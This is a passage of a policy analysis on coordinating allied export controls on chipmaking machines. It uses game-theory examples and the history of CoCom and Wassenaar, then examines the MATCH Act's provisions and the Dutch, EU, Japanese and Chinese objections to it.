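The allies also benefit unequally from the controls. The United States wants to keep China behind in AI, where American companies lead. Reiners argues that European governments do not share that aim, and that Europe even benefits when Chinese models compete with closed American ones. Europe is becoming tougher on China, but mainly to protect its industries from Chinese overcapacity and make its supply chains less dependent on China. On this view, a Dutch minister who bars another machine harms the Dutch economy to protect an American lead. American officials would answer that Dutch security also suffers if China's armed forces get better computers, which is true but harder to quantify.

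The American and Dutch governments also differ in bargaining power. When Chinese controls hurt American industry, the United States could offer to suspend the Affiliates Rule in return for relief. The Netherlands negotiates alone over its own export licences, within EU trade policy, and may suffer for American decisions. Reiners expects Beijing would readily make an example of the Dutch to discourage other countries from siding with Washington.

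The AI boom has weakened the Dutch argument about lost sales, at least while ASML can sell every machine it builds, but it doesn't help carmakers waiting for chips from Dongguan. China has reason not to retaliate against ASML itself, because Chinese fabs still need the company's machines, parts and engineers, but other Dutch and European companies lack that protection.

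## Ways to organise controls among allies

When a government bars its toolmakers from selling to China, they lose the sales immediately, but the ban improves security only if China cannot buy similar machines elsewhere. Each ally can therefore be tempted to keep selling while the others stop. Since the 1940s, Western governments have tried several kinds of agreement to prevent this, with mixed results.

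### Why each ally is tempted to sell

In this example, countries A and B each have one toolmaker, and a Chinese fab could use either company's machine. Each government decides whether its company sells or withholds. The points are illustrative and combine security and income, with A's result first.

| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A sells** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

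If B withholds, A gets 6 by selling and 5 by withholding. If B sells, A gets 3 by selling and 0 by withholding, because China gets its machine anyway and A's company loses the order. A does better by selling in both cases, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sell and get 3 points each, although each would get 5 if both withheld.

A penalty for selling changes the result:

| Penalty for selling | A's points for selling or withholding if B withholds | The same if B sells | Outcome |
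|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 5 | 3 or 0 | Both sell |
| 2 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 0 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | −1 or 0 | Both withhold |

Once the penalty exceeds 1, joint withholding is stable, because neither country can gain by exporting while the other withholds. Above 3, withholding is each country's best choice regardless of what the other does. Between 1 and 3, each country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to withhold. With a penalty of 2, for example, A should withhold only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

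An agreement needs a larger penalty when sales can be kept secret. If only one forbidden sale in four is detected, the penalty must be four times as large. It must then exceed 4 to keep joint withholding stable and 12 to make withholding the best choice in every case.

Allies that expect to deal with each other for many years may keep to shared controls without a formal penalty. A country that sells to China while its partner holds back gains 1 point in the first year, but if the partner then starts selling too, it loses 2 points in every later year. The threat of those losses weakens as Chinese toolmakers improve, because an ally that expects to lose the Chinese market soon anyway would bear them for fewer years and has more reason to sell while it can.

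Coordination matters much less when the fab needs both machines and neither company can build the other's. Suppose A makes the lithography machine and B the etcher. If either country withholds its machine, China cannot build the fab, and both countries get the 5 points of joint withholding. A gets only 3 if both sell, so it gains by withholding and does not need B's consent. The Dutch refusal to license EUV machines came close to this case, because no other country could supply one.

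Machines from two countries that are not interchangeable now can become competitors within three years. The United States took this risk when it imposed export controls alone in October 2022.

The example also assumes that both governments prefer joint withholding to joint selling. If B valued joint withholding at only 2 points, the two countries would disagree about the aim, and A would have to pay B or threaten it. Dutch ministers want narrower controls than Washington does, and may prefer joint selling for some of the disputed machines.

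### CoCom's common list

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the longest trial of joint controls. Western governments set it up in 1949 to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc and closed it in 1994. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a report from the US National Academies, lists CoCom's 17 members at the time: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

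CoCom's members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and each enforced the lists under its own law. A government that wanted to approve the sale of a listed item generally had to ask the other members, and any of them could veto the sale. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes CoCom as a gentlemen's understanding without a treaty, and notes that the United States used its veto most often.

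The veto dealt with backfilling, since no member could openly accept an order that another had blocked. But CoCom had no way to punish a government that left part of the agreement. During the Korean War, its members adopted tighter restrictions on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 and other members followed, while the United States kept its own embargo on China.

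Members also enforced the common list unequally. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that only the United States controlled re-exports, in which a buyer in one country sends the goods on to another country. In the 1980s, according to the National Academies, CoCom called for national controls of "equal effectiveness", including on re-exports. CoCom's Paris office was short of staff, space and equipment.

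The Toshiba-Kongsberg case showed how damaging weak enforcement could be. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so Toshiba Machine described the equipment as a simpler model when it applied for a licence, and Japanese officials approved the application.

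An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985. Japan initially found no violation, and the affair became public only in 1987. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. The submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is uncertain how much the machines contributed.

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about a thousandth of the machines' reported price, and gave two managers suspended sentences. Trade bans hurt the company far more. Japan barred it from exporting to communist countries for a year, and in 1988 the US Congress banned its products for three years. Japan also lengthened prison terms for export violations and hired more licensing staff.

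In the example, CoCom had a common list, but the expected penalty for violating it was too small. The veto could not stop a sale that the exporter had disguised, and the other members learned of the sale only because someone in the trade disclosed it. The main penalties came from national governments after the machines were already in use.

Historians and policy writers disagree about CoCom's record. According to ChinaTalk, it worked "for all intents and purposes", despite constant complaints at the time. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, conclude that it did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that the regime's growth weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The two assessments differ partly because they use different standards, since a regime can slow a rival's industry without stopping every important purchase.

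Chipmaking is in one way easier to control than submarine propeller production was, because an advanced fab needs hundreds of machines and years of parts and support, while four milling machines were enough to matter for propellers. But the temptation to sell is greater now. China provided more than a third of the largest toolmakers' revenue in 2024, whereas the Soviet bloc was a small customer for most Western manufacturers.

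### Wassenaar and national discretion

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 but dropped the veto that CoCom members had over each other's exports. Members agree by consensus on which goods to list, but each government alone decides whether to approve a sale. A member that approves a sale another has refused should notify the rest within 60 days, but by then the refusing country's supplier may have lost the order and the machine may have shipped.

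Wassenaar suited its original purpose, which was to prevent destabilising weapons build-ups rather than to hold back one country's industry. Its members include Russia but not China, and any member can block a new list entry, so they are unlikely to agree on controls against China, Russia's most important partner. In a 2023 brief, the think tank CEPA also found that such arrangements focus too narrowly on weapons to suit controls aimed at a country's technological rise.

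The consensus rule let CoCom's strictest member block an export, but it lets Wassenaar's least willing member block a control. Wassenaar still gives its members a common technical language. The American and European lists, for example, both use the code 3B001 for chipmaking machines, which makes it easier for a smaller group to copy an entry.

### Small groups with matching lists

A few governments can agree on controls and then write the same entries into their national laws. CSET estimates that American, Dutch and Japanese companies have more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking machines, so their three governments can cover most of the supply. The 2023 understanding between these governments took this form.

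Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls that understanding a political success because the allies imposed joint controls in peacetime and outside the existing regimes. She attributes this partly to long technical consultations and to goodwill from the allies' cooperation on Russia. But she considers it a single tactical victory, since Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control.

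The United States has sometimes rewarded governments that adopt similar rules. When it imposed export controls on Russia in 2022, it exempted allies with comparable measures from its foreign direct product rules. CEPA reports that this encouraged European companies to keep using American parts. In September 2024 BIS similarly waived its licence requirement for exports of some quantum computers, electron microscopes and transistor technology to countries that had introduced the same controls.

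Waiving licence requirements for allies with matching control lists reduces paperwork for companies and gives the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more confidence that goods will not be diverted through an ally. However, each government can still approve exports that another would refuse, and a later government can drop its list.

Some groups agree on even less. In the White House's *Joint Statement on the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2021), governments promised to work on a voluntary code for surveillance technology. Canada, France, the Netherlands and Britain supported the initiative. Such a code can bring officials together and settle principles, but in the example above it would not increase the penalty for selling.

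### A treaty and a permanent body

A treaty could create binding duties, a staff and a procedure for settling disputes. CEPA describes proposals for a new forum of advanced democracies that would control technology exports to China for reasons beyond weapons proliferation. It recommends that the United States and the EU also work with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and jointly monitor new technologies and chokepoints.

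A formal regime would help the Netherlands in particular. EU law allows the Commission to update the common control list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international arrangements, so a formal regime could make it easier to extend a Dutch control to the rest of the single market. CEPA also favours a European export control agency, which a European Parliament committee had recommended, to oversee a system that 27 governments now run separately.

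The main objection to a treaty is the time it would take. The United States needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one, and CEPA says an ordinary update to the EU's control list takes about a year. Negotiators could put the technical thresholds in an annex that officials can amend without a new treaty, but the members would still have to decide who may change it. One government could block an urgent addition if changes required unanimity, while majority voting could oblige the Netherlands to restrict ASML after losing a vote to countries with no comparable company.

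A public treaty would also make it harder to deny that the controls target China, which the Dutch and Japanese governments have avoided saying. China-US Focus argues that the main test for a successor to CoCom is whether its members can agree on how to do business with China. CoCom's members at least had a common military adversary, and even they disagreed about how much to trade with it.

### One country's law applied to everyone

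The United States can try to avoid these negotiations by applying its own law to foreign companies. It did so in 1982, during a dispute over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply turbines and other equipment, some of it based on American designs.

After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 the administration extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The ban covered contracts they had already signed.

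France and Britain ordered companies to deliver anyway. Washington responded by cutting several of them off from American supplies, so a company could face punishment whether it delivered or refused. In September a Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to honour a contract for Soviet-bound seismic equipment. The judge held that the American rule did not excuse the company from delivering. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the gas began to flow in 1984.

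The pipeline dispute shows that a US penalty can fail when a company's own government imposes an opposite one. It is a weaker guide to whether the United States could enforce such a rule on chipmaking machines, because toolmakers need continuing supplies of American parts, which BIS can threaten to withhold. European governments also wanted the gas that the pipeline would carry.

Unilateral rules also give customers a reason to find other suppliers. CEPA cites the tighter American limits on satellite exports in the late 1990s. The American industry's share of worldwide revenue fell from more than 60 per cent to 41 per cent by 2005, and China and other countries found alternative suppliers. The telecommunications slump after 2000 makes it hard to say how much of the fall the controls caused, but unilateral controls work worst when other countries have capable makers, as they did for satellites.

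The Dutch government again objects to this method in the pending American bill, saying the bill's reach over ASML's sales is unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

### The parts of a working regime

None of the arrangements so far has combined common rules with common enforcement.

| Part | CoCom | Wassenaar | United States, Netherlands and Japan since 2023 |
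|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for goods | Common list | Common list | Overlapping national lists |
| Common list of buyers | None; controls applied to whole countries | None | None |
| Licensing | Any member could veto listed exports | Each government decides | Each government decides |
| Data exchange | Members saw requests for exceptions | Notices of some refusals and approvals | Private contacts |
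| Inspection | National and uneven | National | National |
| Compensation | No common fund | None | No published scheme |
| Removal of items | List reviews | Consensus | No published joint rule |

Shared criteria would have to state the purpose of controlling each item and the physical test that identifies it. If one government wants to keep China behind in AI and another wants only to prevent weapons proliferation, they will often disagree about new machines. They could still agree to control a narrow group of machines relevant to both aims, such as equipment for making the most advanced logic chips, and leave the rest to national law.

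A common buyer list would cover the machines that fabs use for both old and new chips. EU governments, which have no Entity List of their own, could start by sharing a confidential list of suspect fabs and affiliates. Dutch officials could use it when they assess licence applications for machines already subject to export controls. Without a change in the law, the list would not stop sales of other machines.

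Allies can align their licensing without giving each other a veto. Under a "no-undercut" rule, a government that receives an application must check whether another member has refused an essentially identical sale, and consult that member before approving it. EU governments already do this among themselves, and the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, has a similar policy. The rule exposes backfilling before delivery rather than 60 days afterwards. It would work better if members also agreed how long a refusal triggers consultation and who settles disagreements.

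Members need to exchange data to enforce shared controls. They could compare orders, refused licences, serial numbers and the location of installed machines. A Chinese buyer that divides an order among three countries may look harmless to each government. But order books are commercially sensitive, and a Japanese toolmaker would not want an American competitor to see its customers' details. A small secretariat could collect the data and pass on only matches and warnings.

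Foreign officials cannot inspect a Chinese fab without Beijing's cooperation. The toolmakers' engineers see more than governments do, and some machines send back operating data. Governments could make a sale conditional on reports about where a machine is and what it produces. A ban on servicing would conflict with this approach, because it would remove the engineers best placed to notice that a machine had moved to an advanced production line.

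Penalties would also have to reflect the odds of detection. Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine operated under different legal systems, and a modern machine can involve even more jurisdictions. Allies could agree on minimum fines and joint investigations, and could refuse export privileges to a company that had deceived any one of them. Otherwise companies have a reason to route a doubtful order through the country with the weakest enforcement.

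Compensation can change a country's incentives as much as a penalty can. In the example, paying a country 2 points for withholding has the same effect on its choice as fining it 2 points for selling. However, members would have to pay the compensation every year, whereas nobody has to pay a penalty that deters sales.

Insurance would be cheaper. Suppose members set a penalty of 2 points and also promise slightly more than 1 point in compensation to any country that withholds while its partner sells. Each country then does best to withhold, regardless of what the other does. If both understand this, both withhold and no compensation is paid.

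Members would also have to measure losses by profit rather than sale price. If a toolmaker loses the sale of a $60 million machine that would have cost $35 million to build, it loses $25 million. If another customer takes the machine a few months later, the toolmaker loses only the cost of the delay. Because ASML cannot meet demand, protection against Chinese retaliation may be worth more to the Netherlands than payment for lost orders. Allies could, for example, share stocks of critical minerals or support carmakers that lose access to Chinese parts. CEPA likewise advises Washington to offer incentives instead of coercing its allies.

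Finally, a regime needs a rule for removing items, or its list will tend to grow, as Lind and Mastanduno describe. In 1991 the National Academies proposed cutting CoCom's industrial list sharply and presuming approval for the remaining items if the buyer accepted end-use conditions that members could verify. A chip regime could let each entry expire after, say, three years unless members renewed it. Any single government could end a control if renewal required unanimity, or keep one indefinitely if removal did.

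The usual reason to remove an item from a control list is that the target country can make it or buy it elsewhere. Before removing a chipmaking machine, members should check that Chinese equivalents are in volume production, not just prototypes. They might also keep controls on the best models while releasing those that Chinese companies can match.

### Proposals since 2025 and Pax Silica

Most recent American proposals try to bring the allies closer to American rules. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States must rally its partners to keep machines from China. The House members' threat to cut off American components if allies miss a deadline sets a clear penalty for selling to China, but it does not settle who would compensate an ally for Chinese retaliation.

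The Trump administration's main alliance project on chips and AI, Pax Silica, relies much more on cooperation and investment. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains from minerals to data centres. At the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, described its three lines of work as membership, policy and projects (Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*). About two dozen countries and the EU have since joined.

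The founding declaration of Pax Silica commits its signatories to very little on export controls. In the copy that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attached to its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), signatories recognise the value of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" where sensitive technologies are at stake. Under this wording, each government keeps its own policy. The text does not mention export controls and contains no common list, licensing rule or penalty.

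The version published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* is slightly stronger. In it, the governments speak of "coordinating the enforcement" of their policies and of protecting technology from "countries or entities of concern", two phrases missing from the Japanese copy. Even this wording would not oblige any government to refuse a licence.

The Pax Silica declaration sets out no process for aligning export controls, though supporters have described a more ambitious plan. Asia Times quoted a statement that the grouping "commits us to a process" of aligning them, which may be the American intention. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the document a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy, and CEPA's *Pax Silica* finds its commitments vague and its membership criteria unclear.

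The Netherlands could therefore join Pax Silica without giving up its position on ASML. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, signed in Washington on 23 June 2026, the same week that the Dutch government was lobbying there against the pending bill. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to improve coordination and create opportunities for European business.

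A second document, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, is more closely related to export controls. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists its ten signatories, which include the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain. They planned five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a definition of sensitive technology that covers components, knowledge and production processes. The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations.

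*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, nevertheless condemns the declaration's signatories as an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of customers. So far, the signatories have not adopted the joint controls that would justify this criticism.

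*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes a planned $250 million American fund attached to Pax Silica for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or officials had spent. The fund could make membership more attractive, but its announced purposes do not include compensating a toolmaker or its government for lost sales to China.

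The State Department has also offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to pick out suspicious ones. The system might catch smuggled chips or spare parts, but it would do less to stop a Chinese front company from buying machines openly and later moving them to an advanced fab.

The new working group on technology security could still become useful if its members compared the licences they had refused or agreed on technical thresholds. The full Pax Silica membership is too broad for such confidential work, since it includes Kazakhstan, which belongs to a customs union with Russia. But the ten countries that signed in San Francisco did not include the Netherlands, the country that matters most in lithography. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reported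 that the Dutch, Germans and Swedes were expected to sign within days.

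## The MATCH Act and the allies' response

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would give allied governments a few months to match American controls on chipmaking machines. If they did not, American law would apply to the machines that their companies sell to China. None of the arrangements that the allies have made since 2023 penalises governments that let such sales continue. The bill appeared on 8 December 2026 in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which Congress hopes to pass before the end of the year.

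### The timetable

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out the procedure in most detail. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, offered this rewritten version of his own bill in April. Its deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

- Day 1: The Commerce and State Departments open talks with every friendly country that makes a chokepoint machine or component.
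- Day 90: They finish a review that names the chokepoint machines and the key fabs.
- Day 120: They tell Congress which allies have not adopted matching controls and what incentives might persuade them.
- Day 240: They certify that all the allies have matched the controls, or list those that have not.
- Day 300: The deadline expires for good if Commerce has used its one waiver, of up to 60 days.

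Commerce may use the waiver only if the State, Defense and Energy Departments agree and the allies concerned are already taking steps that American officials can verify.

To comply, an ally would have to put a country-wide control on the chokepoint machines, with a presumption of denial, and apply the same presumption to anything a key fab ordered, even a pump or a valve. American negotiators would also ask allies to require licences for servicing in those fabs. An ally could use other legal means if they had "the same practical effect". Neither requirement covers fabs that foreign companies already own and run in China, but a plant that Samsung built there later would not be exempt.

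If an ally missed the deadline, Commerce would have to control exports of that country's chokepoint machines to all of China and bar that country's companies from supplying the key fabs with anything subject to American law. Under the bill, that includes any foreign product with any controlled American content, and any product containing a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. BIS already presumes that nearly every machine contains such a chip. Dutch and Japanese exports now escape American licensing mainly because BIS exempts 33 countries, and the bill invites Commerce to remove that exemption.

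The $60 million immersion machine in the earlier example needs only a Dutch licence today. If the Netherlands missed the deadline, the machine would also need an American licence, which BIS would normally refuse even if the buyer made only 28-nanometre chips.

If a country later matched the American controls, Commerce could lift them from that country after showing Congress its evidence and explaining how it would monitor the country. If American officials found that the country had materially weakened its own controls, including through how it handled licences, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The act would expire after five years.

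The substitute has two apparent drafting problems. First, officials must certify to Congress by day 180 that every sale of a chokepoint machine to China needs an American or allied licence, but the rules creating that requirement are not due until day 240. Second, the servicing rule also covers countries that meet the deadline. If only the Netherlands missed it, Japanese engineers in key fabs would need American licences too, at least until Commerce lifted the requirement for Japan.

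### Which machines and fabs count

Under the substitute, a machine or component is a chokepoint if no country of concern makes, in high volume, one comparable to the world market leader's product. The text does not define "comparable" or "high volume". China is the only country of concern that matters here. Officials must also consider particular components, including lasers, optics, radio-frequency generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. If they leave one out, they must explain why and certify that the government has no information to the contrary.

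The substitute automatically counts as chokepoints everything in control-list entries 3B001 and 3B002, plus the lithography machines in 3B993 without that entry's overlay limits. This adds immersion machines with an overlay above 2.4 nanometres, which neither American nor Dutch rules now list as advanced equipment. All of this equipment would remain a chokepoint for the life of the act, even if Shanghai Aishengna caught up with ASML.

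The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines the test more precisely. Chinese toolmakers would have to produce enough to meet 75 per cent of current demand in the countries of concern. Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would also have to be at least as willing to buy the Chinese machine as the market leader's. By the earlier estimate, Chinese companies supplied roughly a quarter of the dry etchers that Chinese fabs bought in 2024, so they would have to triple that share to meet the production requirement.

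The other half of the Senate test may be impossible to pass. A chipmaker in Taiwan or the United States might avoid even a good Chinese machine for political reasons, and the bill lets officials weigh "any other relevant factors" besides cost and performance. Officials would also judge Chinese production as it stood on the day of enactment. Read literally, that rule would prevent later Chinese progress from ever taking a machine off the list.

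The versions also differ on which companies they cover. All of them cover every Chinese toolmaker, as well as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which they identify by reference to a 2022 law on federal purchases. The substitute would apply to all of SMIC's plants, whereas the current end-use rule treats each building separately. The Senate bill adds Huawei, Hua Hong and any organisation with a joint venture or research agreement with one of the companies listed, which could cover many partners that make no advanced chips.

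| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of machines and fabs due | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Longest waiver | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licensing policy | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Machines named | All immersion DUV, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and others | The same | All immersion DUV and the most advanced listed types |
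| Huawei and Hua Hong named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The substitute is less strict than the original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which Baumgartner and ten colleagues had introduced less than three weeks before. The substitute sets a later deadline and replaces a policy of denial with a presumption of denial, which leaves room for exceptions. The original would also have denied licences for servicing. The substitute requires a licence for servicing but says only that officials must review applications "under the same standard", which could mean a presumption of denial or just the same treatment by every government.

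The Senate bill puts more emphasis on persuasion. It describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" for the allies as the best and most lasting way to align controls, and it would require officials to brief Congress on possible incentives within 90 days. It does not specify or fund the incentives, so an ally that feared Chinese retaliation would not know how it would be compensated for agreeing, although it would know the penalty for refusing.

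### Into the defence bill

Baumgartner tried to attach the bill to the House's defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the substitute's 240 days but makes several concessions. American officials would have to consult allies in drawing up the list. They could also send some certifications and reports to Congress in confidence, which would suit governments that prefer to align quietly. Commerce would no longer need the formal agreement of three other departments to use the waiver, though it would still have to coordinate with them.

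The June text also changes the standard of comparison from the market leader's product to "the product sold by the United States and allied supplier countries", which could make the test easier for China to meet. If a Chinese immersion machine matched Nikon's but not ASML's, officials could argue either way about whether it was comparable. The change matters more for etching and deposition equipment, because immersion machines are on the automatic list.

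The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and negotiators from both chambers then worked on a joint text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The MATCH Act could still have been left out. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on the morning of 8 December that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the Act was too broad and expected it to be delayed until the next year unless Congress amended it in time.

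Later that day, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee from both parties and the chairman of the House committee released the joint text, which includes the MATCH Act (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The House, the Senate and the president still have to approve it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a much better chance of becoming law than it had as a separate bill.

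The new version names immersion machines and two kinds of advanced bonding machine, which join chips together, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). None of the April or June versions names bonding machines. Commerce would have 150 days to issue rules, so they would be due by 30 May 2027 if the president signed the bill on 31 December. Commerce would also extend American controls to machines from allies whose own controls did not keep pace. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix, remain exempt from the new country-wide controls.

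McGuire told Reuters that the machine controls were weaker than in the original bill. The deadline is as short as before, so the revised bill probably covers fewer machines or fabs, or gives officials more discretion.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that China is exploiting gaps between American and allied controls. They call for aligned rules that prevent circumvention and create "a level global playing field". Chen and Tozzi link this aim to China's military ambitions.

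Allied toolmakers continued sales and servicing after the Americans withdrew, which is good evidence for the argument about gaps in the controls. The bill would close these gaps whether or not the allies cooperated.

The sponsors also want to protect American toolmakers. Under both the House substitute and the June amendment, the act does not require American controls that the allies do not match in practice. The substitute also forbids Commerce to use the waiver in ways that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. A company that has lost business to a foreign rival can reasonably demand equal treatment, but this is a commercial aim, and it gives the Dutch and Japanese governments grounds to suspect that Washington wants to protect its industry as well as its security.

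### What the allies and Beijing object to

The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands, not American policymakers, must decide what Dutch companies export to China. Prime Minister Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerdsma promised to do everything in their power to get the bill scrapped. In the second week of December, Sjoerdsma left a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates for two days of talks in Washington.

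Under the sponsors' texts, an ally that matched the American controls would still issue its own licences, which partly answers this objection. The Netherlands could keep its country-neutral law and case-by-case review, provided it refused the same machines in practice. But American officials would judge how it used those powers, and could reimpose American controls if they thought Dutch licensing had become too lenient.

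Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioner for trade, objected to the procedure in early December, saying that allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation and should not impose them on one another. Every version of the bill begins with diplomacy, but the allies would negotiate knowing what would happen if they refused. Only the June amendment expressly requires Washington to consult them on which machines to list.

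ASML calls the proposed restrictions counterproductive because they would speed up China's development of competing machines. Evidence from Chinese fabs suggests that restrictions do make the fabs more willing to try domestic machines, which supports ASML's argument. But it also suggests that China has long intended to replace foreign machines, as the bill's supporters argue.

ASML could lose a large share of its Chinese business. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, nearly everything ASML expects to sell in China this year. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the substitute would still let ASML sell dry lithography machines to ordinary Chinese fabs and immersion machines to existing foreign-owned ones. ASML could also sell many of the blocked machines elsewhere while demand exceeds what it can build.

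Japan has more companies at stake, including Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. For Tokyo Electron, the ban on supplying key fabs could matter more than the country-wide controls, because many of its machines are not on Japan's control list. The Japanese government usually handles such disputes quietly. A public American deadline would make it harder for the government to present its controls as independent of Washington's, or to delay wider limits on servicing without an open dispute.

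Chow reported that Beijing described the American measures as a threat to global supply chains when Congress moved to put them into the defence bill. The Nexperia dispute shows that such disruption is possible, although in that case China blocked the exports. China is also poorly placed to object to American claims over foreign goods, because it made similar claims in its own rare earth rules, which are now suspended. It could reinstate them if the bill became law.

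### If an ally refuses

The Netherlands might miss the deadline for matching the American controls even if its government wanted to comply. It could probably meet the demand for country-wide controls under existing law, since it already requires export licences for most immersion machines and can refuse them. The demand for restrictions on key fabs would be harder to meet, because the Netherlands cannot restrict a particular company without EU sanctions.

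Washington's strongest means of enforcement would be its control over American components. The substitute lets Commerce restrict what foreign toolmakers may do with parts already subject to American law, so Cymer might have to stop supplying lasers for machines bound for China. Neither ASML nor Tokyo Electron could easily risk losing its American parts. Commerce would also write to the heads of allied toolmakers to explain the new rules and penalties, so they could not claim to be unaware of them.

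Servicing would be harder to police, because a Chinese engineer employed by a Dutch subsidiary can repair a machine in Shanghai without sending anything across an American border. The substitute suggests that Commerce use an existing rule against servicing or otherwise dealing with illegally exported goods. That rule fits machines that reach China in breach of the new controls much better than the many that China bought lawfully.

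The European Union has two laws it could use in response. The first, its 1996 blocking statute, forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them. The Commission would first have to add the MATCH Act to the statute's list, and ASML could then be punished in Europe for complying with the act and in the United States for violating it. European companies were in a similar position during the pipeline dispute of 1982. When the EU used the statute to protect trade with Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. ASML depends on American parts as well as American customers, so the statute would probably not keep it selling machines to China.

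The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since 2023, would put the pressure on the United States instead of ASML. It allows the EU to respond with tariffs or with limits on trade in services and on access to public contracts when another country uses trade measures to force a policy on a member state. A threat to control Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changes its export rules seems to fit that description. But a qualified majority of member states would have to agree that coercion had occurred, and countries without a large toolmaker might not want a trade war over ASML.

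China could also punish companies that comply, since a 2021 law lets Chinese organisations sue those that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. Refusing to match the American controls might still have one advantage for the Dutch government. If American law stopped the sales, it could tell Beijing that it had opposed the ban. It could not say this about a matching Dutch control, which would be its own decision.

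### What the administration could still decide

The bill directs the Commerce and State Departments, which answer to the president. The substitute requires them to extend American controls to any ally that fails the test, and it gives the president no general waiver. The departments would still decide whether an ally's controls have the same practical effect, and a friendly administration could accept a Dutch promise to refuse most licences. They would also choose which machines to add to the automatic list and how to bring allied exports under American law.

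Under a presumption of denial, BIS could also soften the law considerably by granting enough individual licences for Dutch exports. The original House bill and the Senate bill would leave much less room for this because they set a policy of denial.

Companies would have difficulty challenging these decisions in court, because the House versions adopt a provision of existing export control law that shields most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. It would be hard for ASML to contest a strict rule or for an American toolmaker to contest a lenient one. Congress would have to rely on the reports the bill requires and its control of the departments' budgets to oversee the decisions.

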